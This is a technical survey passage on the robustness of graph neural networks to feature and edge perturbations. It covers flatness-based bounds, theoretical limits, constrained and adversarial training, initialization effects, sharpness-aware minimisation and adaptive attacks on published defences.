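A small gradient at a training point $x_*$ does not by itself limit the output at a nearby point $x$. To extend the bound, Ma and Ying turn a change of input into a change of weights. There is a matrix $W_1'$ with $W_1'x_*=W_1x$, so the altered network gives the same output at $x_*$ as the original does at $x$. The required change satisfies

$$\|W_1'-W_1\|_F\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x_*\|}\,\|x-x_*\|.$$

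With the same norms as before, an input change of 0.1 corresponds to a weight change of at most 0.05. If the weight gradients do not grow too much within that distance, the input gradient at $x$ is also limited.

Ma and Ying's covering condition requires most new data to lie close to a training example. The probability that a new point is further than $\delta$ from every training point must be less than $\varepsilon$. This is realistic only if the data have few effective dimensions, because halving $\delta$ takes about four times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface but about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

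Word features like those in Cora fit this condition badly. If each feature is 0 or 1, two papers that differ in a single word are at distance 1. For any $\delta$ below 1, the condition then requires nearly every new paper to contain exactly the same words as some training paper.

### A GNN that aggregates once

The following derivation extends the argument to graphs and does not come from any of the cited papers. Suppose a GNN first computes $m_i=\sum_jS_{ij}x_j$ for each node $i$ and then applies an ordinary network to $m_i$, without using the edges again. The aggregated feature $m_i$ takes the place of the input, so $\nabla_{W_1}f_i=g_i\,m_i^\top$. A change in $x_j$ reaches $m_i$ with weight $S_{ij}$. If $s_i$ is the row of $S$ that belongs to node $i$, the gradient with respect to the whole feature matrix satisfies

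$$\|\nabla_Xf_i\|_F\le\|W_1\|\,\frac{\|s_i\|}{\|m_i\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f_i\|_F.$$

The bound weakens when the features being averaged cancel. Take a node that averages itself and three neighbours with weights of 1/4, so that $\|s_i\|=1/2$. Let $\|W_1\|=2$ and let the squared weight gradient be 8. If all four feature vectors are equal and have length 4, then $\|m_i\|=4$ and the squared input gradient is at most 0.5. If two of the vectors instead point the opposite way with length 3.6, then $\|m_i\|=0.2$ and the bound rises to 200. If the vectors cancel completely, the first-layer gradient is zero however sensitive the output is to each neighbour, so the flatness of the minimum gives no information about that sensitivity.

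Cancellation cannot occur if the features and the entries of $S$ are non-negative, as with word features and the GCN's operator. Then $\|m_i\|$ is at least $\|s_i\|$ times the length of the shortest feature vector involved, so the bound is no worse than for a network without a graph. With a Laplacian operator, $m_i$ is close to zero wherever neighbours resemble each other.

The argument is valid for SGC, which aggregates and then applies a single layer of weights, but it doesn't help compare the sensitivity of different solutions. With squared error and one output, the trace of the Hessian is the mean of $\|m_i\|^2$, which does not depend on the weights. All solutions are therefore equally flat, although those with larger weights are more sensitive to input changes.

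### Why the step fails for several layers

In a deeper GNN, the first-layer weights affect a node's output through many nodes at once, and the gradient becomes a sum:

$$\nabla_{W_1}f_i=\sum_j g_j\,m_j^\top,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the output at node $i$ with respect to $W_1m_j$. The norm of this sum no longer splits into a product, and its terms can cancel even if the features do not. Suppose that, near the current weights, the output is $3wx_1-3wx_2$, where $w$ is a first-layer weight and $x_1=x_2=1$ are the features of two neighbours. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $3(x_1-x_2)=0$, but the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $3w$. The loss is flat in $w$ at this node, and yet a change to one neighbour's feature alters the output.

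A two-layer GCN with ReLU units and non-negative features is an exception. Let $v_r$ be the output weight of hidden unit $r$, and let $b_{rk}\ge0$ be the total weight of all two-step paths from node $k$ to the target through nodes where the unit is active. The gradient for the unit's first-layer weights is $v_r\sum_kb_{rk}x_k$. All terms of this sum point in broadly the same direction, so

$$\|\nabla_{W_1}f_i\|_F^2\ge\min_k\|x_k\|^2\sum_{r,k}v_r^2b_{rk}^2.$$

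The squared input gradient is at most $\|W_1\|^2$ times the same double sum, so the original inequality still holds. With three layers the inequality can fail, because a first-layer unit may raise the score through one neighbour and lower it through another.

### Rescaling the layers

Flatness depends on a network's weights as well as on the function they compute. A ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $\alpha$, so multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged but can change the flatness. The same is true of a GCN without bias terms, because aggregation is linear.

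The table shows three choices of weights for $f(x)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, with training point $x=1$ and target 1. All three define the same function for every $x$.

| First-layer weight $w$ | Output weight $v$ | Trace $T$ | Squared input gradient | Bound $w^2T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 1 | 1.0001 |

A sharp minimum can therefore have a small input gradient, as the last two rows show. The inequality holds for every choice of weights, so the smallest of the bounds is a valid limit for all three. The excess in the second row comes entirely from the output weight's contribution to the trace. With only the first layer's gradient, the bound is exactly 1 in every row. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown similarly prove that sharpness measures that rescaling does not change tighten the bounds.

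Ma and Ying reply that training does not normally produce very unbalanced layers. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant. In the example, $w^2-v^2$ stays at zero if both weights start at 1, so training cannot reach the second or third row. This argument does not cover comparisons between models with different architectures or starting weights. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, Chen and colleagues found a general link between sharpness and input sensitivity only after correcting for the scale of the weights and inputs, and some types of model did not follow the trend.

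### Imperfect fits, averages and whole edges

The formula for $T$ requires an exact fit with squared error, but GNN classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. For two classes, the curvature from one example is $p(1-p)\|a_i\|^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a class. If the score for the correct class is 10 higher than the other, then $p(1-p)\approx0.000045$. A confident model can therefore seem extremely flat even when its output gradients are large. One can still calculate the trace for squared error after training, but the step size no longer limits it.

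If the fit is not exact, the loss can rise in proportion to the perturbation, and curvature does not measure this rise. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample to a certificate that Walter and colleagues had derived from a measure of flatness. Three training examples share the input $x=1$, and two of them belong to class 1, so the best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. The three gradients sum to zero, but none is zero. Moving $x$ to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.0023, over 210 times the certificate's limit of 0.000011.

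The missing term also mattered in trained image classifiers. Opazo changed the features in the last hidden layer by 0.1 per cent of their length, and the loss rose by more than the curvature term allowed for every one of 10,240 combinations of model and image. A corrected bound includes the gradient $g_h$ of the loss with respect to the features $h$:

$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\le\|d\|\,\|g_h\|+\frac{D_W^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2,$$

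where $D_W$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. This holds for changes $d$ of any size. For a GNN whose last layer is a linear classifier, it could turn a limit on embedding drift into a limit on the increase in loss.

Ma and Ying's inequality is also an average over training examples. On Cora with 140 labelled papers, a mean squared gradient of 2 could come from a value of 280 at one paper and zero at the other 139. The average also excludes the 2,568 unlabelled papers, whose labels the model is meant to predict. The step-size limit is weak here too. Kipf and Welling used all labelled papers in every training step, so $B=140$. They also used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, so a threshold of $2/\eta$ does not apply directly.

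Edge edits raise a further problem, because they are not infinitesimal. In the single-aggregation model, flatness does limit the effect of a tiny change in an edge weight:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial S_{ij}}\right|\le\|W_1\|\,\frac{\|x_j\|}{\|m_i\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f_i\|_F.$$

For the node with four equal feature vectors, this is about 5.7, so increasing one edge weight by 0.01 changes the output by roughly 0.06 at most. Adding a whole edge can activate hidden units that were inactive at every training node. Suppose one such unit contributes $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m-1)$ to the output, and $m$ is below 1 for all training nodes. The unit adds nothing to the trace or the input gradients, but if a new edge raises $m$ from 0.9 to 1.2, it adds 2 to the output.

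Covering arguments can rule out such jumps only if they apply to the aggregated features after the edit, and an attacker has a strong incentive to choose edges that give those features unusual values.

### Training that reaches fragile networks

Gradient methods can also converge to a fragile network when a robust one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks trained to separate two classes. Their training examples have length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions and are nearly at right angles to one another.

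A robust network for such data has one hidden unit per example, each active only near its own example. If the examples are exactly at right angles to each other, changing a prediction requires a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/4$. With $d=10{,}000$, the perturbation must be longer than 25, compared with an input length of 100.

Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, leads to a different kind of network. With the logistic or exponential loss, once the network classifies every example correctly, its weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting all examples with a margin of 1 using the smallest weights. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such network is vulnerable to a perturbation in the direction

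$$\sum_iy_ix_i,$$

where $y_i=\pm1$ are the labels. Its length is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ examples and classes of comparable size. Subtracting the same vector from all positive examples, or adding it to all negative ones, reverses the predictions.

A linear classifier shows where this size comes from. For examples at right angles, the smallest weight vector with margin 1 is $\sum_iy_ix_i/d$, which has length $\sqrt{m/d}$. With 3,333 examples in 10,000 dimensions, this length, which is also the size of the input gradient, is 0.58. Even with a gradient this small, a perturbation of 1.7, less than 2 per cent of the input's length, brings any example to the boundary. The classifier keeps its weights small by using one direction for all the examples, and an attacker can exploit that direction.

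The theorem requires a small training set relative to the number of dimensions, or at least few examples exactly on the margin. For Cora's 140 training examples with 1,433 features, it would require the cosine between any two inputs to be below about 0.002. Two papers with 20 words each that share one word have a cosine of 0.05. The theorem therefore does not cover Cora's word features, and averaging over shared neighbours would make the inputs even more similar. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, though, the same perturbation changed almost all labels even when the training set was much larger than the theorem permits.

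*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) analyses clustered data, where the implicit bias of gradient flow can help a network generalise but still leave it vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Good accuracy on new data is therefore not evidence that a network is robust to such perturbations.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of any model that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow. With $n$ examples, $d$ input dimensions and $p$ parameters, it has the form

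$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, this gives about 10 with 1,000 parameters and about 1 with 100,000.

The central assumption is isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of the data. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Suppose the labels are random zeros and ones. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes at least one of these values with probability below roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The chance that a given function fits $n$ random labels is then about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p\ge nd/L^2$.

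*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists two further conditions of the theorem, that the labels contain noise and that the model's output depends smoothly on parameters of limited size. Recent work covers other cases, including classifiers in *The Price of Robustness* (2026) and networks with weights of any size in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026).

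A two-layer GCN with 16 hidden features has about 23,000 weights on Cora, and with 140 labelled papers the formula gives a constant of about 3. But the theorem assumes independent examples, whereas linked papers share features, and there is no reason to expect isoperimetry for sparse word lists. The law also concerns only the features, not the edges. Even where the law applies, enough parameters make a smooth fit possible but do not ensure that training will find it. The law is also consistent with small gradients at the training points, since a function can be flat at every training point and steep in between.

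### Data geometry below the edge of stability

The limit on curvature constrains some hidden units much more than others, depending on the training data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, analysed two-layer ReLU networks whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$. This condition limits a weighted total of the hidden units' sizes, and each unit's weight includes the square of the share of training examples on which it is active. Through this factor alone, the size of a unit active on half the examples counts 2,500 times as much towards the limit as that of a unit active on 1 per cent.

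If a dataset lets a network isolate each example with its own unit, flatness hardly restricts memorisation. Liang and colleagues prove that, for any distinct points on a sphere, a network can fit arbitrary labels at a very flat minimum. For example, suppose $n$ points lie at distance 1 from the centre and at least 0.1 apart, with labels of +1 or −1. The network can assign each point one hidden unit that is aimed at it and inactive at all the others, with an output weight of ±1. The trace of the Hessian is then 3 and its largest eigenvalue is $3/n$. Each unit needs a first-layer weight vector of length 200 to rise from 0 to 1 over such a short distance, so shrinking a training input by 0.5 per cent reduces the network's output there to 0.

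This example satisfies Ma and Ying's inequality, but only because $\|W_1\|$ is at least 200. If training keeps the layers balanced, the same function has a trace of about 564. Full-batch descent on 1,000 examples could still settle at this solution with any step size up to about 3.5, because the curvature is spread over 1,000 directions. SGD with a step size of 0.1 could not settle there with batches of 28 or fewer examples. Whether flatness excludes such a fragile solution thus depends on the step size, the batch size and the balance between layers.

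Liang and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent on noisy labels with a noise variance of 1. For points on a sphere in 50 dimensions, the network memorised the noise, and its mean squared error relative to the true function was 1.02. For points on 20 lines in the same space, the error was 0.07. Most units were active on less than a tenth of the sphere data, while many were active on 10 to 40 per cent of the line data. Results on real images resembled those on the lines. With 30,000 examples, a network fitted noisy labels quickly when the inputs were random, but resisted fitting them for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were MNIST images of handwritten digits.

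Their theory attributes the difference to the number of dimensions the data occupy. For data on a mixture of $k$-dimensional balls, the bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks as $n^{-1/(2k+4)}$, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. Even for data on lines ($k=1$), halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples. For data spread evenly through a ball, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) found that the rate worsens as the dimension of the surrounding space grows.

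These results concern generalisation and the memorisation of label noise, so they are closer to training-set stability than to robustness against changed inputs. They do suggest the hypothesis that a graph neural network memorises the labels of nodes with few links more readily, which would add to the fragility that their small neighbourhoods already cause. If features are independent vectors of length 1, their average has a typical length of 0.1 over 100 nodes and 0.5 over four. Nodes with few links would then lie at the edge of the aggregated data, where a hidden unit can isolate them most easily. The effect could be much weaker in a homophilous graph, where features are not independent.

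### What researchers have proved for graphs

The theorems of Ma and Ying, Vardi and colleagues, Bubeck and Sellke, and Liang and colleagues concern networks that process each input separately. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) studied flatness in GNNs through a training method, but focused on generalisation.

The proofs for graphs mostly concern linear models and describe where training ends, not how stable the trained model is. *Convergence of gradient based training for linear Graph Neural Networks* (Patel, Savostianov and Schaub, 2025) proves that gradient flow on a linear GNN with squared error reaches the global minimum exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the graph shift operator and the initial weights. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' result on the preference for regular graphs is of the same kind.

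*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) comes closer to robustness. It proves, under mild assumptions, that gradient flow with the exponential loss leads a linear GNN for graph classification to the maximum-margin solution. With one column of $X$ per node and an aggregation matrix $A'$, an $L$-layer network of this kind reduces each graph to the vector $XA'^L\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and then applies a linear classifier $u$ of length 1. A change $\Delta$ in the features alters the score by at most

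$$\|\Delta\|_F\,\|A'^L\mathbf 1\|.$$

The same margin therefore gives different protection on different graphs. With two layers that each add the neighbours' values to a node's own, the factor $\|A'^2\mathbf 1\|$ is about 40 for a ring of 20 nodes and about 112 for a star of 20 nodes. If both graphs have a margin of 10, an attacker needs a feature change of size 0.25 to reach the boundary on the ring but only 0.09 on the star. Even for this linear GNN, maximising the margin does not maximise robustness to feature changes, because the margin does not measure how strongly each graph amplifies them.

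## Training methods that aim for stable outputs

Ordinary training rewards correct predictions on the training graph, whether or not they are stable, so researchers have changed the optimisation problem itself. The simplest change is a penalty of strength $\mu$ on large weights:

$$\min_W\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}(W)+\mu\sum_l\|W^{(l)}\|^2.$$

Most bounds on embedding drift contain the product of the weight norms, so smaller weights lower the bounds. Smaller weights do not necessarily make the predicted labels more stable, because the margins can shrink along with the drift.

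Gama and colleagues' penalty on $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ instead acts on the frequency response and aims to limit worst-case drift under relative perturbations. With either penalty, the designer chooses $\mu$ before training and learns how stable the model is only afterwards.

### A constraint on the loss

Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro (2021), in *Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning*, let the designer state the required stability in advance. If $S$ is the original graph shift operator and $\hat S$ a randomly perturbed one, training solves

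$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x,S),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x,\hat S),y\big)-\ell\big(f_\theta(x,S),y\big)\Big]\le C\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the perturbations and $C$ sets how much extra loss they may cause. A multiplier $\nu\ge0$ turns the constraint into part of the training loss:

$$(1-\nu)\;\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x,S),y\big)+\nu\;\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x,\hat S),y\big)-\nu C\varepsilon.$$

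The algorithm starts with $\nu=0$ and alternates between two updates:

1. For each batch, it draws a few perturbed graphs and takes a gradient step on the weights $\theta$, with $\nu$ fixed.
2. After each pass through the data, it measures the extra loss on perturbed graphs, subtracts $C\varepsilon$, and adds a small multiple of the result to $\nu$. If this would make $\nu$ negative, it sets $\nu$ to zero.

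In the experiments, $C=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, so the constraint allowed perturbations to add up to 0.05 to the average loss. If the measured extra loss is 0.25, the violation is 0.2, and with the step size of 0.05 the multiplier $\nu$ rises by 0.01. The perturbed graphs gain weight while the model violates the constraint and lose it afterwards. If $\nu$ exceeded 1, the weight on the original graph would become negative and training would favour a higher loss there. This would satisfy the constraint because it limits only the difference between the two losses.

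This constraint is weaker than the same paper's definition of stability, which limits the change in output for every input. The constraint averages over users and random perturbations, and it applies to the loss rather than the output. If a film's true rating is 4, predictions of 3.5 and 4.5 have the same loss, so the prediction can change by a full point without affecting the constraint. However, the method needs only sampled graphs and a loss function, so it could also train models that the filter theorems exclude, such as the GAT.

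Cerviño and colleagues tested the method on the MovieLens ratings with relative perturbations. The table gives the root mean square error, averaged over ten random splits.

| Size of perturbation | One layer, ordinary | One layer, constrained | Two layers, ordinary | Two layers, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| 0.0001 | 0.863 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.827 |
| 0.1 | 0.863 | 0.847 | 0.940 | 0.832 |
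| 0.2 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 1.123 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 | 1.018 | 0.939 | 2.033 | 0.950 |

The constraint made a large difference for two layers, even at perturbations of 0.5, well beyond those in training. For one layer, the differences are smaller than the spread of about 0.1 between splits. The figures in the first row, for the original graph, probably come from a separate evaluation, because a perturbation of 0.0001 lowers the constrained models' errors by 0.02 to 0.03, while increasing it a hundredfold changes them by less than 0.001. Either way, the constraint did not clearly reduce accuracy.

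The paper also proves that the multiplier method comes close to the best constrained solution if GNNs can closely approximate a convex class of functions. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, but the experiments use the smooth $L_1$ loss, which is not strongly convex because it grows only linearly for large errors.

### Adversarial training

Random perturbations rarely resemble an attacker's edits, so adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum:

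$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\hat G)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

The inner problem is an evasion attack on the current model, with the $m$ labelled nodes as targets. In each iteration, the attack searches for harmful edits, and training then updates the weights once to reduce the loss on the altered graph. The method aims for label stability within the budget that defines $\Phi(G)$. It does not certify that stability, because the attack finds strong edits but may miss the worst ones.

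Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all transductive. They objected that, in theory, a model in this setting could store the clean graph. They also found a practical version of this problem in an influential 2019 defence by Kaidi Xu and colleagues, which used self-training. In self-training, a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, and a second model trains on both these predictions and the known labels. The first model made its predictions on the clean graph, which already contained the test nodes.

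Gosch and colleagues measured the separate effects of self-training and adversarial training on Cora, using an attack on 10 per cent of the edges. Self-training accounted for most of the gain in robustness. Adversarial training added little, and without self-training it could make a GCN less robust. They then trained a GPR-GNN in the same transductive setting against a very strong attack. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe perturbations because it had learned to ignore the edges and had memorised the predicted label that went with each paper's words.

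They therefore removed all validation and test nodes from the training graph. In addition to the overall budget, they limited the attacker to changing at most half of any node's links. Their attack, LR-BCD, scores candidate edits with gradients, as PR-BCD does. It then considers the edits from highest score to lowest, accepting each one only if it fits within the overall budget and the budgets of both nodes.

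### What a learnable filter changes

A GCN can respond to adversarial training only by changing its weight matrices, since the weights it gives to neighbours are fixed. GPR-GNN first computes scores $H$ from each node's own features and then mixes them with learned coefficients:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,P^kH\right),$$

where $P$ is the GCN's normalised operator. Training can therefore decide how much to rely on the node itself, its neighbours and nodes further away.

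The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after an LR-BCD attack that could change up to 25 per cent of the test nodes' links. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles, and Squirrel is heterophilous.

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary training | GPR-GNN, ordinary training | GPR-GNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 → 45.3 | 74.2 → 50.8 | 73.7 → 70.1 |
| Cora | 79.9 → 47.9 | 81.8 → 61.7 | 82.4 → 70.0 |
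| Cora-ML | 82.5 → 48.5 | 83.5 → 57.0 | 83.3 → 74.4 |
| PubMed | 77.4 → 52.8 | 78.8 → 54.0 | 80.5 → 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 → 35.4 | 72.8 → 49.7 | 73.3 → 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 → 15.8 | 40.0 → 28.4 | 37.8 → 33.8 |

On Citeseer, adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy under attack by 10.9 points, and switching to a GPR-GNN without adversarial training raised it by 5.5. Combining the two raised it by 24.8, more than the sum of the separate gains. On Cora the architecture contributed more than adversarial training, while on PubMed nearly all the gain came from adversarial training. The adversarially trained models also used self-training, which may account for part of the improvement even though it no longer leaks the test nodes.

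Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.2 points, on Squirrel. It also improved certified accuracy from randomised smoothing. Against three added edges on Citeseer, certified accuracy was 1.7 per cent for an ordinary GCN, 44.1 per cent for an ordinary GPR-GNN and 69.1 per cent for an adversarially trained GPR-GNN.

The limit of half a node's links, rounded down, makes the test easier for poorly connected nodes. An attacker can make no changes at a node with one link and only one change at a node with two or three. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links.

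The same per-node limit also affects what the model learns. Suppose a node has four neighbours with score +1 and the attacker may make two changes. Adding two neighbours at −1 lowers the average to 0.33, which still indicates the right class. Without a per-node limit, an attacker could add ten and lower the average to −0.43, and training would then favour ignoring the neighbours. On the Karate Club network, a GPR-GNN trained against attacks without per-node limits learned to disregard almost the whole graph, while one trained with the limits kept using it.

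Training against PR-BCD, which has no local limits, gave the best protection against that attack. On Citeseer, the model trained against PR-BCD scored 64.3 per cent under a PR-BCD attack and 68.5 per cent under LR-BCD. The model trained against LR-BCD scored 60.9 and 70.1 per cent respectively.

Gosch and colleagues note that the robust filters were less integral Lipschitz than the ordinary ones. This is consistent with the 2019 theorem, which gives an upper limit on drift for small relative perturbations and the worst possible signal, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on actual features after whole edges have changed. A filter can become steeper and still keep more predicted labels unchanged if the changes it amplifies do not push the scores towards another class. The integral Lipschitz condition also matters less for GPR-GNN because its operator is normalised.

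Every weight update requires a new attack, which took 20 steps in these experiments. LR-BCD stores only a block of candidate edges, so training on arXiv used less than 20 GB of memory and took about ten seconds per pass. After training with a 10 per cent budget, an attacker needed twice as many edits to push accuracy below that of a network without edges.

### Initial weights and training length

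Adversarial training is expensive, whereas a different starting point costs nothing. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, argue that smaller initial weights and fewer training epochs, or passes through the data, make a GNN more robust. They define robustness as a limit $\gamma$ on the average, over inputs, of the largest output change within a budget $\varepsilon$. This is a form of embedding stability. For a GCN with $L$ layers and changed features, they prove

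$$\gamma=\varepsilon\Big(\sum_u\hat w_u\Big)\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left(2^t\,\|W_0^{(l)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(l)}\|\right).$$

$W_0$ denotes the initial weights, $W_*$ the weights that training converges to, and $t$ the number of epochs. The sum over $\hat w_u$ depends only on walks in the graph.

The powers of 2 come from a step-by-step limit on the size of the weights. Let $\beta$ be the smoothness constant of the training loss, which limits how fast its gradient can change. With step size $\eta$, the proof uses

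$$\|W_t\|\le(1+\eta\beta)\,\|W_{t-1}\|+\eta\beta\,\|W_*\|.$$

Since the theorem requires $\eta\beta\le1$, each epoch can at most double the first term. The factor per layer can therefore reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, after 100 epochs and about $10^{90}$ after the 300 epochs used in the experiments, which makes the bound too large to be informative. The bound for edge attacks is even larger because it contains the square of the product over layers.

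Ennadir and colleagues point out that $(1+\eta\beta)^t$ can replace $2^t$. If $\eta\beta=0.001$, this factor is only 1.1 after 100 epochs and 1.35 after 300. If $\eta\beta=0.1$, it is about $10^{12}$ after 300 epochs. The bound is therefore useful only when the number of epochs times $\eta\beta$ is small.

Even the sharper version of the bound does not prove that longer training reduces robustness, because an upper bound can grow while the quantity it bounds stays the same. A second result in the same paper assumes a strongly convex loss and replaces $2^t$ with a factor that shrinks as training continues, so the bound gets smaller with more epochs. The loss of a GNN is not convex, so neither result shows whether longer training makes it more or less robust.

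The proof also bounds each layer's gradient by how far that layer's own weights are from their final values, but the gradient also depends on the other layers. The bound for a GIN stays positive when $\varepsilon=0$, even though the output cannot change in that case.

The evidence for the claim is therefore experimental. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and Citeseer, repeated each experiment ten times, and attacked between 10 and 40 per cent of the edges. They tested label stability by measuring the drop from clean to attacked accuracy. As training went on, clean accuracy rose and levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then declined. Larger variance in the initial weights led to larger drops under both PGD, a gradient-based attack, and Metattack, as did larger scaling factors for uniform and orthogonal initial weights.

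The abstract reports gaps of up to 50 per cent between initialisations, but for GCNs with normally distributed initial weights, the gaps were between 5 and 15 per cent under attacks on 30 or 40 per cent of the edges. A non-graph network that classified MNIST images had a gap of around 60 per cent. Two existing defences, RGCN and GCN-Jaccard, also depended on the initial weights. The effect was clear on Citeseer and the citation network ACM but only slight on Cora.

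A plausible explanation is that training leaves part of the random initial weights unchanged. In a two-layer GCN on Cora, the 140 labelled papers and their direct neighbours make up about 700 nodes. Plain gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only in the directions spanned by these nodes' aggregated features, which are at most about 700 of 1,433. Without a penalty on the weights, they keep their starting values in all other directions. A new edge can bring in words whose features have components in those directions, and the model's response to them grows with the variance of the initial weights.

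Choosing smaller initial weights requires no extra computation, but weights close to zero prevent the network from learning well. Stopping training when accuracy under attack peaks requires running attacks during training. Gosch and colleagues did this in their adversarial training, where they attacked the validation nodes and stopped when the loss on them no longer improved. GCORN, a GCN variant with orthogonal weight matrices, controls the weights throughout training, not only at the start. Orthogonal matrices have spectral norm 1 but do not shrink the signal, so they avoid the main drawback of penalising large weights.

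### Seeking flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights during training:

$$\min_W\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}(W+\delta).$$

Moving a distance of 0.1 from a minimum raises the loss by 0.02 if the curvature is 4, and by 0.5 if it is 100. SAM therefore steers training towards the flatter minimum, even if the sharper one has a slightly lower training loss. SAM directly targets flatness, which implies stable outputs only under conditions that do not hold for GNNs in general.

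Each SAM step computes one gradient to find the harmful weight change and a second at the changed weights, so it takes two forward and two backward passes (*Sharpness-aware Federated Graph Learning*, 2025). *Fast Graph Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Enhancing and Accelerating Few-Shot Node Classification* (2024) adapts SAM to tasks with few labels.

Two older methods also perturb the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* reports significant improvements in node and graph classification with negligible extra computation, including for GNNs designed to be robust. *CAP* (2021) perturbs weights and node features together to reduce overfitting. Both methods are mainly meant to improve accuracy on new data.

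More recent work links flatness to the distance from a decision boundary. Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, define the robust radius of an input as the largest perturbation size at which its label cannot change. If $g(x)$ is the margin, then approximately

$$r(x)\approx\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

They found that this radius shrank steadily during training, while test accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. Under the formula, a model can become more confident and more fragile at once. For example, if the margin grows from 2 to 6 while its gradient grows from 1 to 6, the radius falls from 2 to 1. The shrinking radius agrees with the decline in accuracy under attack that Ennadir and colleagues observed late in training.

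The link between the radius and flatness is weaker than Qiu and colleagues propose. Let $a$ be the sensitivity of the loss to the weights and $b$ its sensitivity to the input. A loss increase of $\Delta$ then allows a weight change of $\rho=\Delta/a$ and an input change of $r=\Delta/b$. Qiu and colleagues write the input change as $r=(a/b)\rho$ and treat it as a counterpart of $\rho$. But with $\Delta$ and $b$ fixed, halving $a$ doubles $\rho$ and halves $a/b$, so a flatter minimum leaves $r$ unchanged.

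One paper's training method generates artificial graph embeddings, raises their energy by gradient steps, and fine-tunes the model to classify the results correctly. It uses neither SAM nor edge edits. The energy is $-\log\sum_c\exp(S_c)$, where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, so it is high when all scores are low. A theorem in the same paper states that the energy always falls as the robust radius grows. This cannot hold in general, because adding 5 to every score lowers the energy by 5 and leaves the label, the margin and the radius unchanged.

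The method nevertheless did well in experiments with GINs on data that differed from the training data, for example in graph size or molecular structure. It gave the best result in 12 of 13 comparisons and improved on ordinary training by up to 24.5 per cent on artificial graphs and 12.7 per cent on a drug dataset. The experiments covered natural shifts in the data and did not include an attacker.

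### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can appear strong because the attack was built for a different model. The usual practice was to compute harmful edits on a plain GCN and apply them to the defended model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven well-known ones before running any experiments, and designed an attack for each. These attacks lowered measured robustness by about 40 per cent on average compared with the transferred edits, and almost half of the defences then did worse than an undefended GCN.

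An attacker can easily adapt to GCN-Jaccard, which deletes every edge between nodes whose features have too little in common. This removes most of Nettack's edits, but an attacker who knows the rule can get around it by picking only neighbours that pass the filter. A first version of this attack took about half an hour to build.

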